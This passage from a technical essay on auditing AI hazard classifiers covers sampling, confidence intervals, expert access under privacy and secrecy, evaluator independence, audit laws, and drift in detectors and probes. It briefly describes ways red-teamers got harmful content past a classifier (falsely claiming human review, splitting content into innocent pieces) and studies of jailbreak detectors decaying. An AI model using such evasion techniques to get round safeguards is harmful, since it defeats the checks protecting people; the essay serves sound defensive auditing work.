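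These breakdowns need a sample designed for them. The estimate of 1,090 misses is based on two exchanges, which are too few to divide by language. Even the precision estimate becomes rough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points for 500 flags but about 13 for a language with only 50 of them. An auditor who wants figures for a small group has to sample it as a separate stratum and find experts who read its language, since a translation may lose the detail on which the verdict depends.

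When an audit measures agreement in many groups, some will score low by chance. Reynolds found that hiding the description of expected behaviour reduced one judge's agreement on policy compliance by 16.7 percentage points, the largest drop among three judges. A model that pooled the three results to allow for the noise in each lowered the estimate to 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 25.7. Similarly, if an auditor reports the worst of 20 language groups, that group's gap will probably be smaller in a fresh sample.

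### Intervals

Each published figure needs an interval, because figures from the same audit can differ greatly in reliability. In the worked audit, recall could be anywhere from 28% to 92%, even if the bottom stratum contains no misses. Under the same assumption, and with the flag counts taken as exact, kappa ranges only from 0.29 to 0.45. The 3,500 wrong flags largely determine kappa, so its narrower range does not reflect how little the audit has established about misses.

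A count of zero still needs a confidence interval. Hu and colleagues also tested their system as a guard for an AI agent and found no policy violations in the 48 attacks they could check. Their Wilson interval, which works even when the count is zero, had an upper limit of 7.41% for the violation rate. An agent with no guard also had no violations in these attacks, so the result can't be credited to the guard.

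The interval should also reflect the number of independent cases. Reynolds's 54 answers came from only 18 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similarly difficult. The kappa was 0.14, and resampling whole prompts gave a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.33, so the judge might have done no better than chance.

### One number or a table

Cicchetti and Feinstein responded to the paradoxes by recommending separate figures for agreement on positive and negative cases. In the worked audit, agreement on violations is 0.395, which equals the F1 score, and agreement on permitted exchanges is 0.9998. Reporting both figures at least makes it obvious where the disagreement is.

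Defenders of summary measures think this criticism expects too much of them. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) argues that a chance-corrected coefficient is meant to give a broad picture and cannot answer every specific question about a study. A researcher interested in positive cases can calculate the coefficient for that category. There are also practical arguments for a single number. A developer choosing between two versions of a classifier has to rank them, and a developer with 40 figures to choose from can always publish a flattering one.

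Reynolds takes the opposite view, arguing that any single score depends on hidden decisions about how much each kind of error matters and how common violations are. The worked audit supports this. The original classifier and its more cautious version rank equally on F1, although one wrongly blocks six times as many people and the other misses 66% more violations. Someone has to decide which is worse, and it is a bad idea to leave that decision to a formula's default weighting.

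The estimated counts for each domain and grade, with their intervals, are the best thing to publish because readers can calculate any of the measures from them. If a developer needs one number for a decision, such as recall on prohibited requests at a fixed false-positive rate, it can choose and announce the measure before the audit starts so that it can't pick the most flattering figure afterwards.

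## Privacy, secrecy and independence in access to the traffic

The panel has to read the exchanges that the auditor samples, but the people best able to judge an exchange may not be allowed to see it. Users type medical details, unpublished research and clients' secrets into chatbots, information that the developer has promised to protect. A government weapons scientist may know which detail makes an answer dangerous but be forbidden to explain it to anyone without a security clearance. The developer may not have a record of the exchange, because some customers keep their own records and others have an agreement that nobody keeps any.

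### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear arsenal. The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes a solution in which neither side saw the other's protected information.

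NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. They used what they learned to draw up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

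In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Anthropic took the absence of false positives as a sign that the classifier would not interfere with legitimate teaching, medicine and research.

The three percentages reveal how many of the prompts were harmless. If $c$ is the share of concerning prompts, then

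$$0.948c + 1 \times (1 - c) = 0.962, \qquad c = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. With exactly 300, only about 81 would have been harmless. By the rule of three, finding no errors among 81 is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%.

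An upper limit of 3.7% on the false-positive rate is loose for a classifier that screens real traffic. Suppose it screens 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, 100 of them concerning, and flags 95 of those. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 100 harmless conversations, and its precision would be 49%. At 3.7%, it would flag about 3,700 harmless ones, and its precision would be 2.5%. The test result is consistent with both rates. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false positive.

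Even the 3.7% applies only to harmless prompts like those in the test, which Anthropic calls clear examples. The test was also easier than a blind audit because Anthropic set each prompt's label when generating it, and the NNSA confirmed the label with the classifier's score in view. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Unless Anthropic kept the final test prompts separate from the training prompts, the 94.8% figure is probably too high.

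By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring a limited share of Claude's traffic, and it soon made mistakes that the test had not predicted. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A later step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviewed flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. Grouping would help because a question about how quickly a country could enrich uranium looks more suspicious alone than next to hundreds of similar questions from the same week.

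An auditor should still count these as false positives by the classifier, and report separately that the system as a whole corrected them. The difference matters if a developer later uses the same classifier to block answers, because the user would get a refusal before anyone had grouped the conversations. The later step received only flagged conversations, so it could raise the system's precision but could not find conversations the classifier had missed.

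Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but gives no number of flags and no precision. Its best evidence of detection is that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Those prompts served as seeds, or known test cases mixed into real traffic. Anthropic says that "we" determined the wrongly flagged conversations to be benign, and it does not mention the NNSA reading any real conversations. Apparently the nuclear experts judged the synthetic prompts, and people who know less about weapons judged the real ones.

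### Stand-ins, summaries and cleared readers

Synthetic prompts protect everyone's secrets but can't represent traffic, because they aren't sampled from it and have no sampling weights. A closer substitute would be a weighted sample of real exchanges, each rewritten by someone inside the company to change the personal details and keep the technical content. Each rewritten exchange would keep the weight of its original. The rewriter might remove the detail on which the verdict depends, so the auditor could run the classifier on both versions and discard or redo any pair whose scores differ widely. This check would catch only losses that affect the classifier's score.

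Redaction works better for some secrets than for others. Under a content rule, a virologist can judge the chikungunya grant request without knowing the applicant's name or employer. But if the company also blacks out the proposed mutations, because they are dangerous or commercially valuable, the virologist can no longer judge the request.

Summaries lose even more, as a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026 illustrates. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, each studied about 250,000 real conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw only each category's description and its share of the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that such errors are hard to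 catch when nobody can read the originals. Some questions that worked on the public WildChat conversations failed on Claude's traffic.

Several features that make sense for privacy would defeat a hazard audit. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the tool drops any category with too few conversations or accounts. Violations are rare enough that many would be dropped. The descriptions also tend to "assume the worst", partly because the instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude will report a problem in every conversation if asked to find one. An auditor who relied on these descriptions would probably overestimate violations in ordinary traffic and miss the unusual ones.

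Anthropic also edited or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed in each study. In the worked audit, all violations made up only 0.026% of traffic, so the edited or removed categories could easily contain every miss. There were good reasons for the pilot's restrictions, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. But the pilot was designed to study how people use Claude, and a classifier audit needs verdicts on particular exchanges.

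The company could instead bring in experts who already hold security clearances and let them read the exchanges on its premises. This preserves the text and its context, and it is the only one of these options that lets someone with classified knowledge judge real traffic. But a cleared physicist may be able to tell the company that an answer violates the policy and not why, since confirming that a technical detail is correct can itself reveal a secret. Any second reader or adjudicator would also need clearance. If the physicist relied on an indicator too sensitive for the shared list, the written policy wouldn't contain it, and the auditor should record a gap in the policy instead of a classifier error.

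### Traffic that the customer holds

With zero data retention, the developer deletes a customer's exchanges as soon as it has processed them. The classifier can still run, the developer can still count flags, and seeding would still work, but the experts have no customer exchanges to read. The developer could have a language model label a random sample of exchanges before deletion and keep only the totals, but nobody could then check or correct the labels.

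Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models when it introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so it isn't enough to analyse each interaction and then discard it. Many customers in regulated industries objected. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime.

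Under the new system, a customer such as a bank can store the exchanges in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Anthropic says customers asked for this because many must follow rules about who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports and similar material.

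This arrangement protects the customer's privacy but is less suited to an audit. The bank's reviewers can clear false alarms, but they are unlikely to include a virologist, and they may judge a flagged exchange by the bank's rules instead of the hazard policy. They have little reason to open exchanges that raised no flag. The bank may also prefer not to record that one of its employees tried to build a weapon.

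The exchanges still exist, so the customer could take part in an audit without releasing them. The auditor would supply the policy, the strata and the sampling rates. The customer's cleared experts would read the sample, and the customer would send back only counts, which the auditor would weight and add to the total. To check that different customers' readers apply the policy in the same way, the auditor could give them all the same set of invented exchanges. Anthropic has not announced anything of this kind.

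An audit that leaves these customers out may still be useful, but it measures recall only on the rest of the traffic. The excluded part could be large. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites a CNBC report that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, although revenue is a poor guide to the number of exchanges. The 30-day rule still applies to other subscribers who use the most capable models. Unless the developer keeps the sampled exchanges for longer, the panel has a month to read them and settle its disagreements.

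### What makes an audit independent

A developer has an interest in the result of an audit even if it holds all its traffic and can lawfully show it to experts. The audit is independent to the extent that someone else draws the sample, picks the experts and decides what to publish. Control over any one of these can change the outcome. A developer that draws the sample can leave out a troublesome product, one that picks the experts can favour lenient readers, and one that controls publication can release the precision and withhold the recall.

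An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to AI companies. More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter in September 2026 asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

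On the same day, Anthropic had announced a partnership that seems to fail the second condition. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it said that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's and would test the safeguards, among other tasks. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. The two companies already had a large commercial relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it sells services built on the product it would be evaluating.

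METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but its critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Its arrangement with Anthropic is the most far-reaching so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team has employee-like access and will publish its own risk assessments. Six people have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

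METR's staff don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. They can ask how Anthropic tests its classifiers and read internal results, but unless Anthropic makes an exception, they can't open a flagged conversation and decide whether the flag was right.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the most relevant expertise of the evaluators but less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

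Even with a right to publish, an auditor may be unable to release its most useful evidence. In a separate study published in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A developer could make a similar case against publishing recall for each clause of a hazard policy, since those figures would show attackers which clause the classifier enforces worst. Publishing recall only for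 broad domains would reveal less and still let readers see how many violations get through.

### Government institutes

Anthropic gave red-teamers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute a different kind of access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what they received: classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed, versions of its models without safeguards, direct access to classifier scores, and detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. The red-teamers found that they could get harmful content past the classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it, or by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

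An auditor needs the written policy, the classifier's scores and a sample of real user requests, and Anthropic does not mention sharing any such requests. The institutes can therefore show that a certain kind of disguise gets a request past the classifier, but not how many users try it or how many biologists the classifier wrongly blocks. They would otherwise be natural auditors, since governments employ people with the necessary clearances and don't depend on the developer for money.

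### Audit laws

The closest legal precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their systems. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language and pay for an independent audit every year. The law also lets users take an individual moderation decision to a certified dispute body outside the company.

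These rules come close to an audit of individual decisions, but they have gaps. The Act does not specify whether "rate of error" means the false-positive rate, the complement of precision or something else, so a platform could publish a reassuring figure by choosing its denominator. The dispute bodies see only cases that users bring to them, so their results have the same weaknesses as complaints. The Act was also written for services that carry material their users post, and it is unclear how far it covers a classifier that blocks a chatbot's own answers.

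American states have taken up AI audits in measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The California bill, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. The register could help identify qualified auditors, but registration would not entitle them to read customers' conversations. A law that requires an independent audit of a developer's safety procedures can still leave the classifier's decisions unchecked, because an auditor can confirm that the company follows its procedures without reading any flagged exchanges.

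None of these arrangements is known to have given independent experts a weighted sample of a hazard classifier's real decisions. An outside auditor could make such a review partly independent without reading customers' data. The auditor would set the sampling rates, draw the random sample from a list of exchange numbers, approve the company's panel of cleared experts, and secretly add seeds to the panel's reading queue. The auditor would also compare the list with the number of requests the company's servers had handled, to make sure that it didn't omit any product, as Anthropic's flag logs omitted the contractor platforms.

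## Drift in attacks, traffic, model capabilities and policy versions

An audit's results apply to the period it sampled. A classifier's precision could fall from 30% in March to 20% in September without any change to the classifier. *Drift* is any change over time in how well the classifier agrees with the reference verdicts. It happens mainly because people disguise violations in new ways, harmless traffic changes, the model becomes more capable, or the developer amends the policy.

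### Four causes and their signs

The starting point is the worked audit, in which the classifier correctly flagged 1,500 of 10 million exchanges, wrongly flagged 3,500, and missed 1,090 violations.

**New forms of violation.** Suppose attackers send 1,000 additional violations in a new style, and the classifier catches only 100 of them. Recall falls from 58% to 45%, but precision rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. An auditor who reviews only flagged items would see a small improvement. If attackers instead switch 1,000 of their existing violations to the new style, precision also falls, to about 23%, because the classifier makes fewer correct flags while the number of wrong flags stays the same.

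**Changes in harmless traffic.** A disease outbreak might lead many people to ask about viruses and add 2,500 wrong flags. Precision then falls to 20% while recall stays at 58%. News from the Middle East affected Anthropic's nuclear classifier in this way. Precision can also fall even if the classifier treats harmless users as before; for example, it drops to 18% if half the violators leave. The auditor should therefore track the false-positive rate as well.

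A more capable model can change expert verdicts even when the policy and the users' requests stay the same. Some policies forbid "meaningful help" towards a weapon. Asked to find the flaws in a program, a weak model may give vague advice, which the panel would permit, while a strong one lists flaws that an attacker could use, which the panel would not permit. Even an identical answer can get a new verdict. An outline that omits the hardest step gives little help if the model can't supply that step, but a lot if the user only has to ask one more question. When experts become stricter for this reason, recall falls because some exchanges the classifier passed now count as violations, and precision may rise because some flags that were wrong are now right.

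If a new policy permits something the developer used to forbid, every old verdict on that subject is out of date. Disagreements will cluster under the amended clause.

An *anchor set* helps tell these causes apart. It is a fixed set of exchanges that the panel judges again at intervals and that the auditor runs through each new version of the classifier.

| What changed | Sign in fresh traffic | Sign in the anchor set |
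|---|---|---|
| Form of violations | Recall falls, precision may hold | None |
| Harmless traffic | Precision falls, recall holds | None |
| Model capabilities | Recall usually falls, precision may rise | Experts change verdicts under the same text |
| Policy text | Disagreements cluster under one clause | Experts' verdicts differ between the texts |
| The classifier itself | Precision, recall or both change | The classifier changes its verdicts |

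Several of these changes can happen on the same day. Anthropic designed the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1 to block the same exchanges as those of Fable 5, with one exception for finding software vulnerabilities. But it also widened the safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber capabilities. An auditor who scores against the written rules might see more wrong flags after such a release, because the margin widened while most of the rules stayed the same.

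### How fast detectors go out of date

Attackers' habits change quickly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a detector that nobody updates. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people shared and voted on them, and the researchers used the votes to simulate which ones people would have tried each day. They took the other jailbreaks from online forums and labelled them by hand. The harmless queries came from WildChat.

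Researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 99.7% for one retrained weekly.

Recall was still about 95% after nine months, but misses had become 27 times as common. The decline could be much faster in hazard traffic. The website supplied only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so many of the later attacks reused wording that was already in the detector's training data, and the study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. When the researchers tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from their data, even the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. They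 also assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes, so their results cover new attacks and changing traffic but not new capabilities or new policies.

Later evidence from a working product shows larger failures. The security company Sangfor put a small safety classifier into production on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June the company had found 15 new threats the classifier needed to handle. When the researchers tested the March version on six of these, it caught only 43% of requests for help to gamble, a category of harm it had not learned.

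The same version caught 97% of harmful requests written in a new attack style, but it also flagged 67% of harmless requests in that style. It seems to have treated the style as a sign of harm. A new form of attack can therefore reduce precision as well as recall if harmless users start writing that way too.

Fixed tests would not have revealed these problems. The March version had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.94 on six general benchmarks, but 0.22 on a new category of political misinformation. Ming and colleagues chose threats that existing classifiers struggle with, so these figures overstate the average decline. None of the new categories involved weapons. But the threats came from real customers' traffic. The whole period was about two months, so an annual audit would have been far too slow.

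### A new model under an old probe

A classifier can also drift when nobody has changed it. A probe like the one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes the model's activations as input. If the developer replaces the model and keeps the probe, the probe applies its old weights to the new model's activations, which are different.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated version of the model. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, it fell by about 95%, and recall fell from 74% to 37%.

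Checking only AUROC, a common measure of classifier performance, would have missed all of this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more prompts cross the threshold.

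The developer can detect most of these shifts without expert verdicts by rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts after each update. Shire and Kim used the mean and spread of the new scores to estimate how many harmless prompts would cross the threshold. In the first part of their study, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Harmless prompts can't be used to measure changes in recall, so the developer also has to rescore known violations.

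Eight of the ten large rises came from the first part of the study, where most updates turned a raw language model into a chat model, a bigger change than an ordinary upgrade. In the second part, which mostly compared successive versions of chat models, three of nine comparisons met the doubling-or-halving criterion. Shire and Kim also changed the input format between the two parts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. They assume that the developer keeps the old probe, but a careful developer would probably retrain it or at least reset the threshold.

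### Anchor sets and the two-by-two

Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, out of their main comparisons because Meta had changed its categories of hazard between them. If a classifier and its rules change together, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which change altered the score. An anchor set can, if the auditor uses it like this:

1. Draw the set from audited traffic, record the sampling weights, and add enough borderline exchanges to cover every clause. Store each exchange with its context and the model's answer.
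2. When the policy changes, have the panel judge the whole set under the old text and the new one. Readers should not see their earlier verdicts. The auditor can't simply reuse the old verdicts, because experts may have become stricter or more lenient since they gave them.
3. Run the old and new classifiers on the same exchanges. The developer has to keep the old classifier in working order and, if it includes a probe, the model that it reads.
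4. Keep the set out of training. A classifier that has learned the anchor set will score well on it whatever happens in real traffic.

If the policy refers to uplift, the readers also need to know which model's capabilities to assume. The auditor can have them judge each exchange twice, once assuming the old model's capabilities and once assuming the new one's. Otherwise a stricter verdict could mean either that the model has become more dangerous or that the readers have become more cautious.

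This invented example uses 1,000 cyber exchanges and omits the weights for simplicity. The old text forbids finding vulnerabilities in software and the new text permits it. Under the old text, 400 of the exchanges are violations. Of these, 120 involve finding vulnerabilities, so 280 are violations under the new text.

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| **Old classifier** | 150 wrong flags, recall 75% | 250 wrong flags, recall 71% |
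| **New classifier** | 95 wrong flags, recall 51% | 100 wrong flags, recall 71% |

A developer could report three different reductions in wrong flags from this table. Wrong flags fall from 150 to 95 (37%) if the developer uses the old text throughout, from 250 to 100 (60%) if it uses the new text throughout, and from 150 to 100 (33%) if it judges each classifier by the text in force at the time.

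The amendment alone makes the old classifier look worse, because its 100 correct flags on requests to find vulnerabilities become wrong under the new text. The new classifier lets 95 of those requests through. Measured against the new text, it removes 150 of the old classifier's wrong flags, 95 by following the amended rule and 55 through more accurate classification of requests that both texts permit. The auditor should report the two numbers separately, because only the 55 would count as an improvement if the policy had stayed the same.

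Old labels also distort recall. Both classifiers catch 200 of the 280 exchanges that are still forbidden, but someone who scored the new classifier against the old verdicts would see recall fall from 75% to 51% and might call off the release.

### The 60% claim of September 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it announced that its new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes this "in part" to a rule change that lets users have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Anthropic had already made this change for Opus 5 in July, permitting vulnerability discovery in source code but still blocking it in compiled programs, where attackers use it more often.

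The new permission can explain a fall in false positives only if Anthropic counted Fable 5's blocks on this work as false positives, even though Fable 5's rules required them. The 60% therefore seems to correspond to the right-hand column of the table, where the new text applies to both classifiers. It could also be based on a general notion of benign content that follows neither text. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of the fall came from the new permission, so it could be a few percentage points or nearly all 60.

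The announcement's definition of a false positive is a flag on benign content. The system card's definition excludes blocks that the developer intends, so under it a wider safety margin could reduce the number of false positives without unblocking anyone.

The baseline is also unclear. The system card compares the new safeguards with those of Fable 5 at launch, and the announcement compares them with "the previous safeguards". The stricter classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's findings came between the two releases. If the 60% is measured from that version, part of the improvement only reverses the increase in wrong flags that the stricter classifier caused.

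The announcement also gives a figure of about 60% for the fall in cyber interventions per session among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. It would match the fall in false positives if nearly all interventions had been mistakes, or if correct and mistaken blocks had fallen at the same rate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported only the per-session figure. At the June launch, Anthropic had said that Fable 5's safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this doesn't show how many of the interventions were wrong.

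Users probably got fewer needless refusals, and permitting defensive work was a reasonable way to achieve that. But the announcement doesn't report recall, so readers can't tell whether the new safeguards still catch as much of what the policy forbids. Reporting recall for each of the four cells of the two-by-two would show whether they do.

### Adding a clause and monitoring afterwards

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured what happens when a policy gains a clause that the classifier was not trained on. The new clause prohibited a model from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contained nothing harmful. They tested three existing safety classifiers. Two had not been trained on such a rule, and on one of the two datasets their recall was about 12 percentage points lower for the new clause than for the rules in their training. The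 third had been trained on such a rule and caught 91% of violations of the new clause.

Sandoval and Topcu corrected the classifiers without retraining them, by adding small probes that read a classifier's internal state and estimate how likely its verdict is to conflict with the policy. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. If a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it. This raised recall on the new clause to within 1.8 points of recall on the old rules, on the same dataset. It did not improve the classifier that already knew the clause.

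The probes can also warn the developer of drift without expert labels. If they mark many more verdicts as suspicious than they did on earlier traffic, something has probably changed. The classifier's own flag rate is a poor signal of new attacks, because violations it misses don't change the number of flags.

To test the alarm, the researchers took ordinary traffic and gradually mixed in a category of harm that was new to the probes, up to 30% of all messages. They did this ten times for each of ten categories, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no attack. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores, would be the better choice for many developers. It also detected all 100 attacks, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms in its 90 clean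 runs.

Neither monitor is sensitive enough to replace an audit of rare hazards. In the worked audit, violations make up 0.026% of traffic, so a share of 11.5% would be more than 400 times the normal level. By the time the alarm typically went off, about 420 messages from the new category had already arrived, and a weapons programme might need only a few.

After each alarm, the researchers bought labels in batches of 300 and used them to update the probes. This restored the earlier standard within four batches in 79 of 100 cases. They also ran five sequences of attacks, updating the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after each repair. Two of the sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm, because the baseline by then included so much material from earlier attacks. An auditor who recalculates the baseline after every change risks the same problem and should keep the original for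 comparison.

The researchers simulated the drift and used a language model's verdicts as the reference. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which a developer has for its own classifier but an outside auditor may not have.

### Control charts and repeated testing

Precision is noisy, and the auditor needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. Suppose the panel reads $n$ flags in each of two periods and finds precisions of $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with the usual 5% test, it needs about

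$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[ p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) \right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes about 290 flags in each period. Detecting a fall from 30% to 27% takes about 3,500 in each period, which is most of the 5,000 flags in the worked audit.

If the auditor repeats the test every month, false alarms accumulate. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Factories have the same problem, and in 1924 the physicist Walter Shewhart proposed a chart to deal with it in the manufacture of telephone equipment. The auditor plots each month's precision and investigates only if it falls outside the limits

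$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a normal precision of 30% and 290 flags a month, the control chart's limits are about 22% and 38%. A false alarm occurs in only about 0.3% of months, and a sudden fall to 20% has a 79% chance of crossing the lower limit in its first month. But an auditor who keeps 20 such charts, one for each domain or language, has almost an even chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

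These limits are bad at catching small, lasting changes. If precision slips to 26% and stays there, the chart will take about 17 months on average to raise an alarm. A *cumulative sum* chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the shortfalls:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + (30 - x_t) - 1.35)$$

Here $x_t$ is the month's precision in percent, and 1.35 is an allowance for noise, set at half the standard error. The auditor investigates when the sum exceeds four standard errors, or 10.8. If precision is 26% every month, the sum grows by 2.65 a month and exceeds 10.8 in the fifth month.

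### Why recall takes longer to track

Charts like these work less well for recall, because the panel finds so few misses. In the worked audit, 0.2% of the exchanges that the probe escalated and the system cleared were violations. If this rate doubled to 0.4%, recall would fall from 58% to 41%. By the same formula, the panel would need to read about 11,700 cleared exchanges in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If two experts each spent three minutes on every exchange, this would take 1,170 hours in total, compared with 29 hours for the 290 flags. Even this calculation assumes no misses among the exchanges that the probe never escalated.

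The auditor can combine several months of passed traffic to get a usable estimate, but the estimate will describe the average of those months. An attack style that appeared in the last few weeks would hardly affect it.

Seeding detects drift faster because the experts have already judged the seeds, and about 290 seeds in each period are enough to detect a fall in recall on them from 80% to 70%. Weekly seeding would quickly reveal that a probe had stopped working after a model update. It would not reveal a new attack style, because the seeds use old styles. Sangfor's classifier similarly kept scoring well on general benchmarks. The auditor has to keep adding seeds based on recent attacks and report results for old and new seeds separately.

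### When to audit early

A regular schedule is too slow for some changes, so the auditor and developer can agree in advance on which events call for an extra check. The check can be small if it targets the likely cause of drift.

After introducing a new model or probe, the developer can rescore the stored harmless exchanges and the seeds the same day. A planned policy amendment calls for a two-by-two comparison on the anchor set, preferably before the new text takes effect. If a capability test shows that the model can help with something it couldn't before, the panel should rejudge the affected part of the anchor set under any clause that mentions uplift.

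A jump in the number of flags suggests a change in harmless traffic, and reading about 290 recent flags will usually show whether precision has collapsed. If flags arrived independently and averaged 5,000 a month, a month's total would rarely differ from that average by more than about 210. But one user can produce dozens of flags, so the auditor should set the limits for a normal month by how much past totals have varied. The auditor should also investigate a sharp fall, especially if a whole product stops producing flags, as the contractor platforms did when Anthropic's filters were off.

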